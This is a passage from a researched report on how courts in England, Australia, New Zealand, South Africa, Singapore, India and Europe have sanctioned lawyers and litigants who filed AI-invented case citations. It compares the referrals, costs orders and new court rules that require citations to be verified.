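The judges referred Forey to the Bar Standards Board, which regulates barristers, and asked it to investigate the truthfulness of her accounts, the deleted list and her supervision. The board does not appear to have published a decision. The judges referred Amadigwe to the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) because he had done too little after the council's warning, although he had not known that the cases were fake. They cleared the paralegal, who had passed on every query and followed instructions.

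### Al-Haroun: a solicitor who relied on his client

Hamad Al-Haroun was claiming £89.4 million from Qatar National Bank and a related company. He and his solicitor, Abid Hussain, filed witness statements to support an application about the timetable. According to the High Court's judgment, 18 of the 45 citations put before the court in the witness statements and correspondence were to cases that did not exist. Many of the others were to real cases that did not contain the quoted words or did not support the point they were cited for. One of the fake cases was attributed to Mrs Justice Dias, the judge dealing with the application.

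Al-Haroun had done the research himself, partly with publicly available AI tools, and Hussain had copied it without checking. Hussain's own barrister told the court that his conduct "could not be worse". Sharp and Johnson called this a "lamentable failure" and thought it extraordinary that a lawyer had relied on his client for legal research.

Hussain filed more fakes than Forey, in a much larger claim, but did not meet the threshold for contempt. The judges were satisfied that he had not known the cases were false. One of them was a decision attributed to Dias herself, which nobody trying to deceive her would have cited. He had also admitted what happened, apologised and reported himself to the SRA, and the judges also referred him. Forey was at greater risk because they did not believe her account. In Lee's case in Ontario, too, the lie about the student did her more harm than the fake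 cases.

### "The law is still right"

People caught citing a fake case often reply that their legal point is correct anyway. Forey argued that other authorities supported the legal principles she relied on, and her side compared the fake citations to a wrong label on a tin with the right product inside. The judges replied that this "entirely misses the point". The Upper Tribunal later explained that false citations matter because a judge who does not recognise a case will look for it, and a false citation sends them on "a fool's errand".

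The High Court judges summarised three earlier cases in which people representing themselves had offered the same defence. In *Harber* (2023), a woman appealing against a tax penalty gave the First-tier Tribunal nine fake decisions attributed to that tribunal, which she said had come from "a friend in a solicitor's office". She agreed that AI might have produced them, but could not see that it made any difference, since there must be other decisions like them. She also asked how the tribunal could know that the tax authority's cases were genuine. The tribunal answered that the authority had supplied each judgment in full and that anyone could find them on free public websites.

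In *Olsen* (2025), the appellants challenged the registration in England of a Danish judgment worth more than €5.8 million. They relied on a summary of a non-existent Court of Appeal case, which they said came from their "extensive legal network". They too insisted that the principles were sound. Mr Justice Kerr decided "narrowly and somewhat reluctantly" not to summon them for contempt. He thought it unlikely that a judge could be sure they had known the summary was fake, and nobody could force them to name the person who had supplied it. Such knowledge is harder to prove against people without lawyers than against lawyers, who are less likely to be believed if they say they did not know how to check.

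Ignorance worked least well as a defence in *Bandla* (2025), where the appellant was a former solicitor challenging his removal from the profession. He cited 25 non-existent cases, denied using AI, and never withdrew or explained the citations, although the SRA had pointed them out well before the hearing. Mr Justice Fordham struck out his grounds of appeal as an abuse of process. In a later case, *Taiwo*, the High Court imposed heavy costs and a limited civil restraint order, which restricts a person's ability to make further applications. CMS's *Taiwo v Homelets of Bath Ltd* attributes the order to persistent hopeless applications, made worse by false citations.

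Another tax tribunal advised such litigants on how to use AI better. In *Zzaman* (2025), a taxpayer's AI-written argument cited real cases that did not support his points. The tribunal suggested using clear prompts, asking for specific paragraph numbers, making sure the tool could search the internet, telling it not to answer if unsure, and asking it for weaknesses in the argument. Sharp and Johnson did not think that either of the last two suggestions materially reduced the risk, and said that the critical safeguard was to check the output against an authoritative source.

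Their objection makes sense, since a model that invents a case may also report its confidence inaccurately. But they did not reject the rest of the tribunal's advice, and some of it has proved sound. Paragraph numbers make checking quicker, and the tests on Thai law suggest that a search tool helps. Neither would have saved Zzaman, because his cases were real and he needed to read them.

### Supervisors and firms

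Sharp and Johnson sent their judgment to the professional bodies and asked them to consider urgently what else to do, because guidance alone had not worked. The problem continued after the judgment, and two months later the Upper Tribunal applied *Ayinde* to a barrister, Mr Rahman, in *MS (Professional Conduct; AI Generated Documents) Bangladesh* (2025). According to Legal Futures' *Barrister referred to BSB for misleading tribunal with ChatGPT*, he first blamed a fictitious case on "acute illness" and later accepted that ChatGPT had drafted his grounds of appeal.

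The Upper Tribunal saw a considerable increase in fictitious authorities in the second half of 2025. In November it decided *Munir*, [2026] UKUT 81 (IAC), together with *Horleston*. Fiza Munir's solicitor, Zubair Rasheed, had filed grounds with several false citations and said that a "part-time trainee" had written them. Under questioning he called the trainee a "very junior caseworker", then revealed that the man was his brother. He could not say reliably how many other cases his brother had worked on. The tribunal referred Rasheed to the SRA.

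The judges held that a supervisor who lets a junior's fake citations through is likely to be more culpable than a lawyer who fails to check their own work. Both fail the tribunal, the public and the client, but the supervisor also fails to train the junior. This ranking of blame is debatable, because the person who drafted the document is better placed to know where a citation came from, but it works well as an incentive. Blaming an invented student, as Lee did, would have made her look worse in this tribunal.

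The tribunal also changed its claim form for judicial review. A lawyer must now sign a statement of truth confirming that every authority exists, that the citation leads to it, and that it supports the point for which it is cited. Anyone whose statement is wrong should ordinarily expect a referral. The statement goes further than Ontario's certificate, which covers only authenticity. A lawyer would have to read *El Gendi* to sign honestly, and would discover that the case does not exist. Like Ontario's certificate, the statement does not mention quotations.

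A signature is a safeguard only if the person responsible for the document signs it. In *Ndaryiyumvire v Birmingham City University* (2025), heard in the County Court at Birmingham, a former student's solicitor, Mr Newton, was responsible for an application that cited two fake cases. Both came from a research function in LEAP, the firm's case management software, and carried the citation numbers of real cases on unrelated subjects. Newton said he was ill and had not reviewed the document. Administrative staff had mistaken a draft for the finished version, signed its statement of truth above his printed name, and filed it.

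The firm withdrew the application within days, after the university's solicitors asked for the cases. Newton argued that a wasted costs order would be disproportionate. Judge Charman accepted that using LEAP was probably reasonable, but objected to what the firm had done with its output. Hands reports in *Alexander Bradford secures wasted costs order against solicitor's firm* that the judge made the order against the firm. Legal Futures' *Judge blames law firm not solicitor for fake AI cases* adds that he did not refer Newton separately, because administrative staff had put the false material before the court and the SRA would hear about the costs order anyway. But on the reasoning in *Munir*, a month later, Newton's failure to supervise his staff would have counted against him.

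### Kumar: striking off

In July 2026 the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal heard its first litigated case about a lawyer's misuse of AI in legal proceedings. It struck Abhishek Kumar off the register of foreign lawyers, though only one of the two separate allegations against him involved AI. Since this was the first such case, it suggests that neither Amadigwe nor Abid Hussain had fought one there by then, though the SRA can also close a case without going to the tribunal.

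The first allegation against Kumar, an immigration lawyer, concerned his criminal conviction for employing a client who he knew had no right to work in the United Kingdom. He had received a community order with 150 hours of unpaid work. The AI allegation arose from his defence. According to *Solicitors Regulation Authority Ltd v Abhishek Kumar* (Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal, 2026), he filed a written answer in March 2026 with wrong citation numbers and real cases that did not support his points. On 8 April the SRA told him about the errors and directed him to *Ayinde*. The next day he sent a correction, also written with AI, that contained more errors, including quotations that the SRA could not find in the cases.

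Kumar argued that *Ayinde* did not apply to him because he was not a solicitor and was not practising. The tribunal rejected this and saw no difference in principle between misleading a court, a disciplinary tribunal and a regulator. Acting for himself did not help him either, because he stood to benefit from his own misconduct. The SRA did not allege dishonesty, but the tribunal found that he had breached the separate professional duty to act with integrity.

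The tribunal wrote that it would have struck Kumar off for either allegation alone, which suggests that careless use of AI can end a career even without a lie. That penalty looks severe beside Lee's six months, and the four cases at the centre of Kumar's answer were all real, but the tribunal gave "very substantial weight" to his having repeated the mistake after a clear warning. It had also decided that the conviction justified striking off, so it never had to choose a penalty for the AI misuse on its own, and it left later panels free to judge other facts differently. A first offence followed by a prompt and honest correction would probably bring a milder penalty.

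### Proposed rules for civil courts

The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts, has been considering whether those courts need rules on AI. Its interim report of February 2026 proposed that lawyers declare that they did not use AI to prepare witness statements for trial. According to Legal Futures' *CJC calls for declaration about AI use in drafting witness statements*, written legal arguments would need no declaration if they named the lawyer taking professional responsibility for them. The Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026) also exempts uses such as transcription and spell checking. The consultation closed in April, and in mid-November the Council's project page, *Use of AI in preparing court documents*, still listed only the interim report.

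These proposals would do little about fake cases, which usually appear in legal arguments rather than in evidence. For arguments, the council would rely on the existing duties of a named lawyer, and Forey and Hussain already had those duties. The Upper Tribunal's form is a more direct remedy because it makes the lawyer confirm the citations. The council's terms of reference are also limited to legal representatives, so its rules would not apply to people without lawyers, who account for most of the British cases on Lee's list.

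## Australia and other jurisdictions

LEAP, the software that produced the fake citations in *Ndaryiyumvire*, had already produced fake citations in a Melbourne case. On 19 July 2024 a solicitor in a family case gave Judge Humphreys of the Federal Circuit and Family Court of Australia a list of cases that did not exist, with summaries. The UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession's *GenAI, Fake Law & Fallout* (2025) explains that he had generated the list with an AI research tool in LEAP and had not checked it.

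The solicitor admitted he had not understood how the tool worked. He apologised, compensated the other side for its costs and told his insurer. Humphreys accepted that the apology was genuine and that the solicitor was unlikely to do it again, but in August 2024 she referred him to the regulator in Victoria. She said the referral was not a punishment, and she kept his real name out of the judgment, known as *Dayal*.

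The regulator restricted Mr Dayal's practice a year later. According to the Victorian Legal Services Board's *Statement on the ‘Mr Dayal’ matter* (2025), he may work only as an employee, and may no longer run his own practice, work as a principal lawyer or handle money held in trust for clients. For two years he must practise under supervision, and he and his supervisor must report to the board every quarter. Lee's suspension in Ontario was shorter than this supervision period, even though she had lied, but Mr Dayal never had to stop working altogether.

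### Why judges refer lawyers who have apologised

Judge Skaros of the same court gave fuller reasons for referral in January 2025, in *Valu v Minister for Immigration and Multicultural Affairs (No 2)*. A solicitor challenging a tribunal's migration decision had used ChatGPT to write submissions that cited non-existent cases and quoted passages that were not in the tribunal's decision. Hearsay's *Senior Practitioner Referred to Regulator for Incorporating Fake AI Generated Decisions* reproduces the judge's account, in which court staff spent considerable time looking for the cases and asked whether they had the right tribunal decision on file.

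The solicitor's barrister argued against a referral, saying that his client was near the end of his career, in poor health and deeply embarrassed, and had replaced the submissions before the final hearing. He added that New South Wales had just issued rules on AI, so nobody would learn much from another examination of the case. The immigration minister's lawyers replied that the fake quotations made this worse than *Dayal*, and that such conduct had to be "nipped in the bud".

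Skaros accepted that the solicitor was sorry and would not repeat the mistake, but still referred him to the regulator. Lawyers were increasingly using AI, Skaros reasoned, so there was a strong public interest in reporting each case as it arose. The solicitor's age, health and remorse might count in his favour, but Skaros left the regulator to weigh them.

On this reasoning, a judge almost never has grounds not to refer a lawyer, however minor the fault, because the growth of AI use is the same in every case. The reasoning is weakest in treating referral as something other than a punishment, since Mr Dayal lost his practice after being referred. If the court only wanted to inform the regulator, it could send an anonymised copy of the judgment. Justice Myers gave a better argument for referral in *Kapahi*, that a regulator can investigate what a judge cannot.

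Referral is also more important because the court tends to withhold names. Publicity helped persuade Myers to end the first proceeding against Lee. When a lawyer is unnamed, publicity can still warn other lawyers, but it does much less to punish the one responsible.

*Oberoi v Douglas* (2026), in Victoria's Court of Appeal, shows why a judge may need the regulator's help. Neilson (2026), in *Disciplinary referral for lawyer caught using AI*, reports that Justice Walker found seven non-existent cases and 12 quotations that did not appear, at least in full, in the cases cited. Her chambers emailed the solicitor, who did not answer. After a second email, copied to the managing partner, the solicitor promised a full response but never sent one. Walker referred the solicitor to the regulator without knowing how the false material came to be included. The judge also dismissed the client's application,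 which had barely progressed in ten months.

### Checking more than existence

In August 2025, Judge Gerrard, also of the Federal Circuit and Family Court, ordered a Western Australian lawyer to pay A$8,371.30 in costs personally, on top of refunding his client in full. The lawyer also had to face his regulator. In *JNE24 v Minister for Immigration and Citizenship*, he had filed documents that cited non-existent cases and authorities that did not support his points. He first claimed to have done ordinary legal research. After Gerrard demanded a sworn explanation, he said that he had used the chatbot Claude for research and Microsoft Copilot to check the result.

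The judge said clients can justifiably feel aggrieved when they pay for a lawyer and get "an amateurish and perfunctory online search". In *Legal principles are not slogans*, Neilson quotes him as also worrying that undiscovered fakes could embarrass the court.

The lawyer told the court he now understood that he should have verified his citations. Gerrard thought this "somewhat simplistic", because checking that a case exists is not enough. A lawyer must also check that the case supports the principle, that no higher court has overturned or distinguished it (held that it does not apply to different facts), and that the principle is relevant to the client's facts. These requirements go further than the Upper Tribunal's statement of truth in England, which does not mention later decisions.

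Gerrard objected to putting false authorities before the court, not to using AI for research. He took the same approach in February 2026 in *Pasuengos v Minister for Immigration*, where an applicant's submissions cited three non-existent cases. Snatch reports in *Hallucinations* (2026) that he referred the solicitors despite their apologies but withheld their names because they had been candid. The lawyer in *JNE24* also stayed anonymous, although he had been less candid at first.

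Courts have continued to make personal costs orders. *$9k penalty for lawyer's 'unacceptable' use of AI* (Neilson, 2026) describes one from September against a self-professed expert in migration law. The order covered his courtroom conduct in general, including his use of AI, so the $9k was not for fake citations alone.

### Native-title footnotes, a murder case and a family appeal

False citations can also refer to evidence. *Murray on behalf of the Wamba Wemba Native Title Claim Group* is a native title case, a claim by Aboriginal people to rights over their traditional land. The claimants' solicitors, Massar Briggs Law, filed a summary with footnotes to anthropological and historical reports. First Nations Legal & Research Services was responsible for producing those reports. Its staff searched their own database and then public ones, and concluded that most of the documents did not exist.

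An inexperienced junior solicitor had written the footnotes while working away from the office, without access to the firm's copies. She searched Google Scholar and used the first result each time. When she later tried to repeat the searches, she got different results and could not explain why. Justice Murphy thought the likely source was generative AI, "possibly associated with Google Scholar", but nobody established how it had produced the titles. The firm's principal, Jason Briggs, was not aware that anyone had checked her work.

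Murphy made the firm pay the other parties' resulting costs on an indemnity basis, which usually covers more of a party's legal bill than an ordinary costs order. But he did not refer anyone to the regulator. According to the Federal Court of Australia judgment, the junior was inexperienced and had trusted a tool that had worked for her before. The firm dealt with the problem as soon as it heard about it, and both solicitors apologised or expressed regret. Murphy thought publishing his reasons was enough to censure them. He gave the reasons orally in April 2025 and published them in July, after colleagues told him false citations were a growing problem.

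This is hard to reconcile with *Valu (No 2)*. The solicitors in that case and in *Dayal* had also apologised, and the regulator's interest in knowing about AI errors does not depend on who made them. Murphy mentioned *Dayal* but decided the question mainly on blame. But even judged by blame, the junior's inexperience does little to excuse Briggs. The English judges in *Munir* would probably have blamed him more than the junior.

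In August 2025 a King's Counsel (a senior barrister) apologised for false citations in a Victorian murder case, *Director of Public Prosecutions v GR*. The defence solicitors had prepared submissions containing non-existent cases and fabricated quotations from a report and a speech to parliament. Their revised version also contained AI-generated errors. The barrister accepted responsibility. Justice Elliott accepted the apology and said that barristers must take "full and ultimate responsibility" for their submissions, and that nobody should use AI for them without independently and thoroughly verifying the result.

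The prosecution had not checked the defence's material either. The other side found the fake citations in *Ayinde* and *Zhang v. Chen*, but that safeguard failed here, in a case with serious consequences for the accused.

In *Mertz & Mertz (No 3)*, a family appeal, three judges of the Federal Circuit and Family Court referred a solicitor to the South Australian regulator and two barristers to the Victorian one. Neilson (2025), in *Solicitor, two counsel referred to regulator for AI use*, quotes the judges' view that regulators should be "aware of examples of difficulties which have arisen from the use of AI". The judges thereby adopted the reasoning of *Valu (No 2)* on appeal.

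The solicitor also had to pay the other side A$10,000 for work wasted because of the AI errors. LEAP, which now publishes advice on responsible AI use, notes that she had agreed to the amount, so the order is weak evidence of what a judge would impose on a lawyer who had not agreed.

Of the 87 Australian cases that the UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession found up to September 2025, 68 involved self-represented litigants and only ten involved legal professionals. For people without lawyers, the main consequence may be lost credibility. In *LJY v Occupational Therapy Board of Australia* (2025), someone cited a non-existent case under a real case's number. The CAUL OER Collective's *Ethical and Professional Responsibility Considerations* quotes the Queensland tribunal's warning that false material weakens a party's arguments and may make the tribunal "less trusting" of their other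 submissions.

### What the Australian rules allow

Each Australian court makes its own rules on AI because no single body governs them all. Four sets of rules matter most for the cases above. The Supreme Court of New South Wales' *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (Gen AI)* (2025) is the oldest of these. The Federal Court of Australia's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Practice Note (GPN-AI)* (2026) followed in April, and the Supreme Court of Victoria (2026) replaced its earlier guidelines in May. The Federal Circuit and Family Court of Australia's *FCFCOA Practice Direction* followed two weeks later.

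| Court | AI in legal arguments | AI in evidence | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court of New South Wales | Allowed, but the author must state in the document that they have verified that the citations exist, are accurate and are relevant | Banned for writing affidavits, witness statements and character references; expert reports need the court's permission | Affidavits and witness statements must state that AI did not generate their content |
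| Federal Court | Allowed if the person responsible has confirmed that the authorities exist and support the point | Allowed if a witness's statement reflects their own knowledge | Required for some evidence, such as AI-made images; otherwise only if the court asks |
| Supreme Court of Victoria | Allowed if the user checks that sources exist, support the point and contain the quoted words | Allowed with particular caution | Only if the court asks |
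| Federal Circuit and Family Court | Allowed after the same checks as in Victoria | Allowed with caution | Expert witnesses only, unless the court asks |

Of the four, only New South Wales bans using AI to write a witness's evidence. The others mainly require people to check AI output, although all four limit what confidential information people may enter into AI tools. Like the Civil Justice Council's proposals in England, the ban does little about fake cases, because New South Wales still allows AI in legal arguments. It requires a statement about citations only from people who used AI, so, like Canada's declarations, the requirement depends on their honesty.

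Queensland's Supreme Court has a narrower rule about the accuracy of references. *Learned Friend or just a Large Language Model?* (Williams, Roe and colleagues, 2026) explains that it applies only to the "responsible person" for the submissions. Like Ontario's certificate, the rule avoids the problem of people hiding their use of AI.

The newer rules address several excuses that lawyers have offered. The Federal Circuit and Family Court will not accept a lack of understanding, which was Mr Dayal's explanation, as a justification. It also tells people not to assume that a tool is reliable because they pay for it, and its rules cover AI built into ordinary software, whatever the seller calls it. The New South Wales rules, by contrast, exclude specialist legal research software that uses AI to search legislation and judgments, so a solicitor who relied on a tool like LEAP's could try to argue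 that the rules did not apply.

Victoria does not let people use one AI tool to confirm another's output, which is what the lawyer in *JNE24* used Copilot for. But they may check citations against original judgments stored inside an AI tool. This distinction is sensible because the check depends on reading the real judgment, and it hardly matters which program displays it. Victoria and the Federal Circuit and Family Court also tell people to check quotations, which Ontario's certificate and the Upper Tribunal's statement of truth leave out.

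The New South Wales rules may change. The state's Chief Justice announced a review of them in November 2025, but Williams and colleagues still treated the existing rules as current in September 2026.

### New Zealand, South Africa, Singapore and India

New Zealand's Court of Appeal took a much lighter approach in *Wikeley v Kea Investments* [2024] NZCA 609. A self-represented litigant had filed a document that appeared to be AI-generated and cited apparently non-existent cases. The court referred him to the judiciary's guidelines on AI for people without lawyers and saw no need to do more. This was proportionate for someone with no professional duties, but it offers little guidance on how courts should treat a lawyer who does the same.

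A South African judge was much more hostile to AI than Gerrard. In *Mavundla* (2025), a lawyer applying for permission to appeal in the KwaZulu-Natal High Court cited nine cases, but the judge could find only two of them. Judge Bezuidenhout ordered the law firm to pay for the extra hearings that followed and referred the matter to the Legal Practice Council, the profession's regulator. She regarded relying on AI for legal research as irresponsible and unprofessional in itself. Taken literally, this would apply even to a lawyer who used AI to find cases and then read every one, which the Australian rules allow.

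In *Tajudin bin Gulam Rasul v Suriaya bte Haja Mohideen* [2025] SGHCR 33, the Singapore High Court dealt with submissions that cited one invented case. A junior colleague of the lawyer responsible had used AI to prepare them, and the lawyer had to pay the other side S$800 personally. The lawyer in *JNE24* paid roughly ten times as much. S$800 makes sense as compensation for the time spent on one fake case, but it would hardly deter a busy firm without the accompanying publicity.

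In India, judges themselves have relied on invented cases. In December 2024 the Bengaluru bench of the country's income tax tribunal decided *Buckeye Trust* partly on the basis of non-existent judgments, and soon withdrew the order. Later a trial judge in Andhra Pradesh cited four AI-invented judgments in a property dispute. The state's High Court noticed but upheld the order because it considered the result legally correct. English judges have rejected a similar defence, that the law is still right even if the citations are fake.

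India's Supreme Court objected in February 2026, saying that a decision based on fake judgments would be misconduct and not simply a mistake in deciding the case. It was concerned with the integrity of the process, so a correct result did not settle the matter. A judge who cites an invented case can also do more harm than a lawyer who does, because the decision binds the parties unless they appeal, and no opponent is responsible for checking the judge's citations before the ruling.

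The European Court of Human Rights has gone beyond costs and referral. *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use* (So, 2026) reported in November that the court had banned a lawyer whose submission was full of inaccuracies and citation mistakes. The Australian judges, by contrast, left decisions about a lawyer's right to practise to the regulators.
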